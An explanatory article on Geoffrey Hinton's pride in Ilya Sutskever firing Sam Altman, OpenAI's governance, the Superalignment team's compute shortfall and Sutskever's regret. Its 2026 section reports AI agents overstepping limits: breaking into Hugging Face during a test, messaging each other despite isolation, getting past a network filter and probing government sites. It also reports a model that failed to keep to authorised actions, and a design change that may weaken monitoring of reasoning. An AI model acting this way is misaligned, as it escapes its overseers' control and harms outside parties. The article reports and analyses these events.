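# Hinton's praise for the firing of Sam Altman and Sutskever's regret over it

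## The two men and the five days of November 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later he was back in the job. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those directors, voted to fire him but wrote publicly three days afterwards that he deeply regretted taking part. On 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he was proud that one of his students, meaning Sutskever, had fired Altman. Both men have warned that advanced AI could end in human extinction, so the difference between their reactions needs explaining.

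### Teacher and student

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Sutskever grew up in Jerusalem, moved to Canada at 16 and completed his doctorate under Hinton at Toronto in 2013. He became known for AlexNet, a neural network that learned to identify objects in photographs, which he built in 2012 with Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky. Mollman (2023) recounts in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* that AlexNet's success showed neural networks were far better at recognising patterns than most people had realised.

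Google bought the small company that grew out of Hinton's research group, and both men went to work for Google. Sutskever left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI at the urging of Elon Musk, another founder. The founders' stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and to do it safely and for everyone's benefit. As chief scientist, Sutskever had a large part in the GPT models that led to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its release in late 2022.

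When Hinton left Google in 2023, he warned that AI companies were racing toward danger with products like ChatGPT. He told the New York Times, in an interview that Mollman quotes, that he could see no easy way to keep "bad actors" from using the technology for harm. A few weeks later he signed a broader warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name comes first in the list of signatories, and Sutskever's is there too. The organisers confirmed the signatures by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

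Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also signed. Altman and Sutskever had therefore both agreed in writing that the extinction risk should be taken seriously, so that was probably not what divided them that autumn.

Sutskever had done more than add his signature. On 5 July 2023 he and a colleague, Jan Leike, announced OpenAI's Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence, by which they meant AI well beyond the level of AGI, could arrive within the decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They also admitted that nobody knew how to control it. Developers usually made models behave by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability,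 test it thoroughly (partly by training some models to misbehave on purpose and seeing whether the tests caught them), and then set many copies of it to work on the problem. They gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and Sutskever made it his main research work. In an interview with MIT Technology Review in October, a month before the vote, he was still discussing how to keep a superintelligence from going rogue.

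### How four directors could dismiss the head of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit, a charity with directors and no owners. The directors later decided that donations would not cover the cost of the work, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit business under the charity to take investors' money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the structure. The charity controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed OpenAI LLC, where Microsoft held 49 per cent. OpenAI GP LLC was also the general partner of OpenAI LP, where investors and employees held their stakes. A general partner runs a partnership, while the limited partners supply money and have no say in running it. The charity's board therefore controlled everything beneath it, even though the charity probably owned half or less of the business that sold ChatGPT.

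Investors agreed to this in writing. They accepted a cap on their returns, with anything above it going to the charity, and OpenAI warned them that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Sutskever knew the arrangement well, since he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written the 2019 post explaining it. They wrote that the mission would come first even if it cost investors and employees their whole financial stake.

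By autumn 2023, OpenAI's for-profit side was worth between $80 billion and $90 billion. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

Six people sat on the board. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever were founders who worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Economist reported in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* that Sutskever and the three independents had lost confidence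 in Altman. Without Sutskever, the independents had three of the six votes, one short of a majority. A year earlier, even four votes would not have been enough, because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd were still on the board, and a board of nine needs five votes.

OpenAI's bylaws, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the charity filed with California's attorney general, set different rules for removing Altman as a director and as chief executive. The directors were also the corporation's "members", and a majority of members could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. To remove an officer such as the chief executive, the board needed either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or the written agreement of every director. On its face, the officer rule would have given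 Altman two days' warning or a veto.

It gives him neither if the steps come in the right order. Four members could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. The remaining four directors, now the whole board, could then immediately dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. This is a reconstruction, not a record of what they did. The 2017 text also allowed no more than seven directors, so somebody must have amended that clause before the board grew to nine, and other clauses may have changed with it.

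OpenAI has since restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, as it explains in *Built to benefit everyone*. Firing the chief executive also seems to have become harder. An expert witness in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, found that since October 2025 it has required the votes of two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of the court documents by the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

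### From 17 to 22 November

On Friday 17 November, around midday in California, the directors fired Altman on a video call. Sutskever had already sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no other reason and no example. It mentioned safety only as one of the departments that Murati, the new interim chief executive, was already running.

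The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee under Murati. He quit the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). At a meeting with the remaining staff, Sutskever defended the dismissal and said the board had done its duty.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but then missed the deadline for doing so. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. The directors also approached Anthropic, a rival laboratory, about a merger, without success. Instead of reinstating Altman, they replaced Murati, the interim chief executive, who had wanted him back. Emmett Shear, the former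 head of the streaming site Twitch, took over as interim chief, the third person to lead OpenAI in three days.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit, so OpenAI staff who wanted to follow Altman now had somewhere to go. The same day, staff wrote to the board that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. They would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed new independent ones, such as Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and brought back Altman and Brockman. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (WIRED, 2023) includes the text of the letter, in which staff also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the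 mission".

The number of signatures grew through the day, so published figures vary with the time of reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who put it at about 500. Fortune later reported more than 700 out of roughly 750. By the end of Monday it was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though 745 is another common figure. Sutskever, who had posted his regret on X that morning, also signed. The staff had addressed the letter to all four remaining directors, so he was demanding his own resignation too.

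That 97 per cent of staff signed the letter shows that the directors could not have kept the company together without Altman, which was probably what mattered most by Monday night. It is weaker evidence that the staff thought him honest or careful. The signatories had a guaranteed job at Microsoft if the threat failed. They also had money at stake if it succeeded, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, describes the sale as a rare chance for staff to turn untradeable shares into cash. Aprill and colleagues say more bluntly that the letter might have meant more from people with no interest in cashing in. None of this proves that any particular person signed for money, and some presumably just thought the board had behaved badly.

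Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out into Tuesday 21 November. Late that day the two sides reached a deal, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. The new board consisted of Taylor as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct. The share sale still went ahead, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. A week later Taylor (2023) wrote that the board was focusing on stabilising the company, finding more directors and improving governance, and that he meant to step down once that was done.

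Aprill and colleagues think that if the directors really believed they could no longer supervise Altman, firing him was a responsible use of their powers, whether or not they had judged him correctly. They also conclude that by then Altman, not the board, seemed to be in charge. It is hard to interpret the five days any other way, since four directors used their legal right to remove him and their decision was reversed within a week.

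### What "safety conviction" can mean

"Safety conviction" can mean at least three things, and someone can have a lot of one and not much of another. This makes it hard to rank the people in this story by how much they cared about safety, with those who fired Altman at one end and those who wanted him back at the other.

It can mean how dangerous a person believes AI to be. Hinton, Sutskever, Altman and Murati had all signed the same one-sentence statement on that question six months earlier.

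It can also mean what a person will give up because of the danger. Hinton gave up his post at Google. Sutskever gave his research time to the Superalignment team, and by voting to fire Altman he risked his friendships at OpenAI and the company he had spent eight years building.

Two people could be equally afraid of AI, and equally willing to make sacrifices for safety, and still disagree about whether firing Altman would help. One might expect OpenAI to be more careful under a new chief executive, while the other might expect 700 of its employees to move to Microsoft, where no charity's board would have any say over what they built. Someone who supported the firing on Friday might come to expect the move to Microsoft by the end of the weekend, while fearing AI as much as before. Or he might find that he was not prepared to sacrifice as much as the firing required. He could write the same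 apology for either reason.

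## Hinton's remark and the charge behind it

### The press conference

The Nobel committee woke Hinton at about one in the morning on 8 October 2024, in what he called a cheap hotel in California. The University of Toronto held a virtual press conference for him later that day. He had slept for two hours, and he brought up Altman little more than a minute after he began speaking, according to Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*.

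Hinton made the remark while thanking people, beginning with two mentors. David Rumelhart had worked with him on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and Terry Sejnowski had worked with him in the 1980s on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. Hinton then said he had been lucky to have many students who were much cleverer than he was, and who had made things work and gone on to achieve a great deal. "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman," he said, adding that he had better leave it there.

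Fortune's *AI godfather says he’s proud his student fired OpenAI boss Sam Altman* is a video clip of the passage, and its transcript confirms the wording that reporters printed. The transcript ends at Altman's name, so the line about leaving it there comes from Hetzner.

When a questioner asked him to explain, Hinton said OpenAI had started out aiming to develop AGI and make sure it was safe. Over time, he said, Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which he thought was unfortunate. ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reports OpenAI's reply that it was proud of "delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that hundreds of millions of people used them safely every week. That doesn't really address Hinton's complaint, because he was worried about future systems smarter than people, not the products OpenAI was already selling.

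About an hour after the remark, Hinton arrived at Google's headquarters for a party celebrating his Nobel Prize. Google executives attended, as did Sutskever, his former student. Sutskever's presence suggests that the two men were on good terms, but it is little evidence of whether he agreed with the remark or had even heard it yet.

The University of Toronto left the sentence about Altman out of its own account of the press conference. Its *In his words* (2024) ends Hinton's thanks to his students at "They've gone on to do great things", just before that sentence, and then quotes his thanks to two colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. It also omits his answer about profits. The university's round-up of worldwide headlines about the prize, *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*, leaves out the remark too, although Fortune had built a whole story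 around it. A university celebrating a prize has an obvious reason to skip an insult to a well-known executive, so little should be read into the omission. Still, the official write-up is a poor guide to what Hinton said about OpenAI.

The complaint was already on Hinton's mind before the press conference, though "I better leave it there" makes it sound like a joke he knew had gone far enough. In a phone call a few hours earlier, soon after he heard about the prize, he had said that governments should force big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that "companies like OpenAI" could not put it "on the back burner". The transcript is on the Nobel Prize website as *Geoffrey Hinton* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2024).

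### The case for firing a careless chief executive

Hinton has not fully argued that the directors were right, but his remarks about AI that week and in the year before it show what the argument would be.

Hinton said at the press conference that "no one really knows" whether people will be able to control things more intelligent than themselves. A year earlier he had told the television programme 60 Minutes that he could not see a path that guaranteed safety, as quoted in Confino (2024), *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. Part of his worry is that when one copy of an AI model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to go through a long and painful process to teach it to somebody else. He also expected such systems to be very good at manipulating people, because they would have learned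 from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He thought there might not be much time, and told the press conference that quite a few good researchers believed AI would overtake human intelligence within 20 years.

In the phone interview, Hinton said he had no solution for AI like the one for climate change, where everyone knows the answer is to stop burning carbon and the only question is whether politicians will do it. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on how to keep control of AI. That research needs a great deal of computing power, and the companies that own the computers can also use them to build products. Hinton wanted governments to make large companies provide the computing power. Until governments do that, the head of each company has a great deal of say over how much safety researchers get.

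OpenAI's structure let the directors overrule the chief executive. If Hinton is right about the danger, a director who thought the chief executive was careless about it would have failed at the main job that structure gave him by doing nothing. Sutskever had more reason to act than most directors, since he had helped write the promise that the mission came first and had publicly warned about human extinction.

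Comparing the two possible mistakes strengthens the case for firing Altman. Firing a careful chief executive would cost the company money and cause a lot of disruption, but keeping a careless one could, on Hinton's view of the stakes, do irreversible damage. So a director wouldn't need to be certain that Altman was careless before voting to fire him.

The weak point is the further assumption that the firing would improve safety, which Hinton didn't explain. He told the Globe and Mail, in an interview quoted in the university's round-up, that AI's development will never be stopped because it will do so much good in areas like health care. If that is true, removing Altman from OpenAI would not have removed the demand for AI or any of OpenAI's competitors. It might not even have stopped Altman, who had an offer from Microsoft within three days. Hinton's preferred remedy, a government rule about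 safety research, would apply to whoever was running OpenAI and to its rivals. In the same phone interview he praised the biologists who met at the Asilomar conferences and agreed on how to handle the dangers of their work. He expected agreement to be much harder in AI because it has so many more practical uses. The vote to fire Altman was a much smaller step than the biologists' agreement, since it involved only four directors of one company.

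It's also fair to ask why Hinton singled out Altman, since Google is a business too and he made his remark an hour before a party there. ABC News observed that he stops short of criticising Google, although he left it to speak more freely. His answer at the press conference contains at least a partial reason for treating the two differently, which is that OpenAI began with a promise to put safety first. He was accusing Altman of abandoning that aim, a charge that doesn't quite apply to an ordinary company. Two months later, in his acceptance speech in Stockholm, he complained about companies in general, which BetaKit reported under the headline *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*.

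### Whether Sutskever "fired" Altman

Sutskever cast one of the four votes to fire Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo cast the other three, and they opposed Altman's return for longer than Sutskever did. If Hinton was proud of people who stood up to Altman, those three deserved his praise more, although none of them had been his student.

Still, "fired" is a reasonable word for what Sutskever did. Without him the independent directors had no majority. The board also chose him to give Altman the news, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

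The bigger problem is that Hinton didn't mention that Altman was back in charge within five days, or that Sutskever had said publicly, almost eleven months before the press conference, that he deeply regretted taking part. Hinton may have thought that Sutskever was right the first time and wrong to regret it, or that the regret was about the damage to the company and not about the judgement of Altman. Or he may have left the regret out because it would have spoiled the remark. A teacher can be proud of something that a former student wishes he hadn't done, so the remark doesn't contradict the regret. But it is evidence only of what Hinton thought of the firing, not of what Sutskever thought of it by then.

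Sutskever's last public comment on OpenAI's safety before Hinton's remark was close to the opposite of Hinton's charge. When he left the company in May 2024, he said he felt sure that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. This is limited evidence of his views, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but departing employees still had a financial reason to be polite. Open criticism was possible, though, as another senior researcher criticised OpenAI publicly that same week.

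Hinton's reason also differed from the directors'. They had said that Altman was not candid with them, not that he put profits before safety. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that in the year before the firing he had been collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). The two complaints can overlap, since a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it can't check how careful he is, but a person can have one fault without the other.

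### The computing power OpenAI promised

As of October 2024, the best evidence for Hinton's charge was OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised. Instead, the team received a much smaller share of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When its researchers asked for extra graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) between reviews, managers routinely refused.

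The promise was vague. OpenAI had offered 20 per cent "over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count it. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for the first three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without technically breaking its promise. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the total. And because the 20 per cent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips.

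None of these readings helps OpenAI much, because it disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The team therefore could not have received the computing power in a fourth year. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

His sources were anonymous. Five said that the shortage got worse after the fight between Altman and the board, but another said it had been there from the start. If that source is right, the refusals were not a punishment for Sutskever's vote, and Sutskever would have known about the problem first-hand when he voted. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. They did not describe Altman refusing a request himself. He was still the chief executive, and a public promise of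 that size was his responsibility, but the reporting is better evidence about OpenAI's leadership as a group than about Altman's motives.

Hinton was proud of his student for firing Altman, but the failed firing probably did some harm to the main project at OpenAI aimed at the danger that Hinton worries about most. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about computing power. He never came back to work after the failed firing, and they said that he had no access to the team's research and no part in directing it. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

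Leike resigned two days after Sutskever. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His posts are stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because he had run the team and made the criticism under his own name.

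Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in reply and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described a plan that relied much more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on working out in theory how to make later ones safe. This could be a cover for spending less on safety. It could also be a real disagreement about method, since many engineers think they learn more from testing an existing system than from theorising about a future one. Leike's complaint about products is harder to explain that way, because a company that merely preferred testing would not need to leave its other researchers short of chips.

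That May, Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers had left in recent months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By late August nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). People leave jobs for many reasons, especially in an industry that competes so hard for researchers, so the number means less than the explanations Leike and Kokotajlo gave.

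OpenAI kept closing safety teams after Hinton's remark. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in Musk v. Altman that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness team. She also testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she dated the end of Superalignment to the same time, but she was probably misremembering, since reporters had covered its closure in May, the week it happened.

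### Safety against profits

Hinton's other word was "profits", and he probably had recent news in mind. BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) noted that OpenAI had just raised $6 billion and was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company with a public purpose, in which Altman would receive shares. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, although in its final form the charity's foundation kept control.

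Altman defended the change in his May 2026 testimony, saying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers made a related point in cross-examining Campbell, when they asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft had supplied.

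This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that seeking profit is itself a sign of carelessness. Safety researchers need chips too, and donations would not have paid for them. Sutskever, Hinton's student, accepted the same reasoning in 2019, when he and Brockman wrote the post explaining OpenAI's first for-profit business. If taking investors' money showed a lack of concern for safety, the charge would apply to him as well. But the argument works only if some of the money reaches the safety researchers, and by most accounts the Superalignment team got far less than OpenAI had led it to expect.

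The jury in Musk v. Altman sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors had to decide Musk's legal claims, not whether Altman cared more about safety or profits.

By 8 October 2024 Hinton could have read about the missing computing power, Leike's resignation, the departures and the planned restructuring. These gave him good grounds for a harsh opinion, though "much less concerned" is a claim about Altman's state of mind, and the evidence was about what his company did. The directors had almost none of this evidence in November 2023, because most of the events hadn't happened yet. Hinton seems to have partly acknowledged this with the words "over time". Later events can show that the directors were right to distrust Altman, but not that they had good enough reasons when they voted,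 and part of what Hinton was praising was Sutskever's judgement at that moment.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

Hinton could not have known in 2024 that OpenAI would hold back some of its most valuable work for the sake of safety several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, after a serious accident. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to investigate, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

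OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 1 September it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attack ability in its own safety rules. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

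On 20 September an agent got past a network filter during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

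These decisions are evidence against the charge. A company that cared about little besides profits would have been tempted to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Anyone who blames Altman for the chips that the Superalignment team didn't get should also credit him with the pauses.

It is less clear how much credit OpenAI deserves. It acted after its agents had already broken into another company, and by then it had commercial reasons for caution too, since few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions. It had also built these systems without the Superalignment team, which it once set up to learn how to control them. This doesn't show that the team would have prevented the break-in. But Leike had warned in 2024 that safety work was losing out to products, and the accidents of 2026 are the kind of thing he and Hinton were worried about.

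Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, whose job included working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email, using access that OpenAI had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

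The three had been warning about a design change in OpenAI's models. The models write out their reasoning in steps, which lets people check what they are doing, and the new design lets them do more of their thinking before they write each step. The change seems to make the models more capable but may make them harder to monitor. The choice is between a better product and a better chance of keeping it under control, and Hinton accused Altman of getting that kind of choice wrong.

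The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for arguing about safety, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them. OpenAI says there was a further breach of trust that the researchers left out of their statements, but it hasn't said publicly what it was, so outsiders can't tell whether the firings support Hinton's charge.

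## Sutskever's statement of regret and his own explanation

### Three sentences on X

Sutskever expressed his regret on X on the morning of Monday 20 November 2023, less than three days after he told Altman he was fired. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote. He added that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI", that he loved "everything we've built together" and that he would do everything he could to "reunite the company".

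Sutskever wrote about "the board's actions" and didn't mention Altman. By Monday morning, those actions included firing Altman, removing Brockman as chairman, choosing Shear and approaching Anthropic. The natural reading is that he wished he hadn't voted to fire Altman, and this may well be right. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Board Member Ilya Sutskever Expresses Regret For Sam Altman's Ousting* has that reading in its headline.

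"Participation" understates Sutskever's role. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors' decision started when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns about Altman. In a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) on 1 October 2025, one of Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate when he sent his memo to the independent directors. He answered, "Termination".

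The second sentence of the post, in which he denies intending harm, makes more sense if he thought he had harmed OpenAI or was about to. His promise in the third sentence to reunite the company was bigger than it looks. With Altman bound for Microsoft and much of the staff ready to follow, the only realistic way to keep it was to bring Altman back.

Sutskever did not write that the board had been wrong about Altman, though he could have withdrawn its public accusation in a few words and doing so would probably have pleased the staff he wanted to win back. His silence is some evidence that he still believed the accusation, but not much. A director who admits to falsely accusing a chief executive may be inviting a lawsuit, so he had a reason to leave this out whatever he thought.

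Sutskever didn't mention safety in his post either. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) repeated a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that he and Altman had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce the harm it might do to the public. The directors had never given safety as their reason for firing Altman, so Sutskever had no public argument about safety to take back. His silence therefore tells us very little about how dangerous he thought AI was, though anyone who thought the disagreement was why the board had acted could take the post as a retreat from caution.

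### The letter to his own board

The staff letter that Sutskever signed the same day went much further than his post. Its signatories wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", a group that included Sutskever.

Hetzner and Ivanova describe the staff as complaining in their letter that the firing had undermined the mission and the company. The original sentence, which International Business Times UK quotes more fully, is narrower. In it, staff said that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and removed Brockman from the board had jeopardised their work. A director who still thought that Altman deserved to lose his job, but that the board had handled the firing badly, could honestly have agreed with that part of the letter.

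Sutskever could not have been comfortable with the demands. If he still believed what he had written in the memo, he was asking for Altman, whom he considered a liar, to run OpenAI again, while he and the other directors who had tried to check Altman resigned. He must then have thought the alternative was even worse.

The staff also complained that the board had given no evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. The complaint was fair, since the directors hadn't shown the staff their evidence, but it was strange coming from Sutskever, who had compiled that evidence himself. His signature is good evidence of what he wanted to happen that Monday, but not of what he thought about Altman's honesty.

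Altman got his job back without a public retraction from Sutskever. Altman was still contesting the accusation on 12 May 2026, when he told the jury in Musk v. Altman that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", according to a CNN report in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He was describing the whole episode, not Sutskever specifically, though it would be surprising if he had meant to exclude him.

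### "Hail Mary"

Sutskever had testified the day before. He called his decision to back Altman's return a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, as Observer reported. Ortutay and O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, also say he backtracked and signed the letter to try to save the company.

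Wang, a reporter for the Bay Area television station KGO, writes that Sutskever described "the situation" as a Hail Mary. Her sentence is about his year of worry over Altman's leadership, which makes it sound as though he meant the firing. Observer's version is more likely, because its quotation is about what would have happened if Sutskever had not acted, which fits Altman's return much better than the firing. Wang also quotes him as saying "I simply care" and "I didn't want it to be destroyed", but her report doesn't separate his two decisions, so it is hard to tell which one he was explaining.

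If Observer is right, the phrase "Hail Mary" suggests that Sutskever supported bringing Altman back because he had run out of better options, not because he had decided Altman was the right chief executive after all.

It also describes his position on the board quite well. His vote had been decisive on Friday, but on Monday the other three directors were still holding out, so he could not reinstate Altman by changing sides. He could do little more than add to the pressure on them. He also testified that he was "not excited" about the other way out the directors had explored, merging OpenAI with another company, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

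Reuters also reports his testimony that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and other OpenAI employees. It is unclear how he then knew that the company was about to collapse.

In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that it would be consistent, but in blunter words. Sutskever heard the executives' prediction in person, and the meeting must have taken place before Monday's revolt became public, because the staff's letter complained about a remark like Toner's.

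The executives who made this claim wanted Altman back, and Sutskever had been avoiding news that might have helped him judge whether they were exaggerating. But by the time he signed the letter, which mentions Microsoft's job offers, he no longer had to rely on their word.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether he had thought that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". By this account, he and Toner agreed that the mission could in principle matter more than the company's survival, but disagreed about whether November 2023 was such a case. He was speaking almost two years later and had had plenty of time to find a principled way of putting it, but his answer at least doesn't suggest that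 he thought OpenAI should survive in all circumstances.

### A rushed process

Eddy also asked whether the process that led to the removal of Altman and Brockman had been correct. Sutskever didn't answer yes or no, but said, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed." When she asked why, he attributed it to the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he again said that the process had seemed rushed.

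This is surprising because Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, as Reuters reports. The directors probably rushed only the final stage. They had no explanation ready that would satisfy the staff or the investors. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that nobody ever told him clearly why they had fired Altman, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer. Sutskever seems to have thought little explanation would be necessary, because he testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

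Sutskever, one of the company's founders, misjudged this badly. He had worked alongside these people for years, whereas Toner and McCauley were outsiders who, by his account, came to the office about as often as the board met. Of everyone on the board, he should have been the one to predict the revolt.

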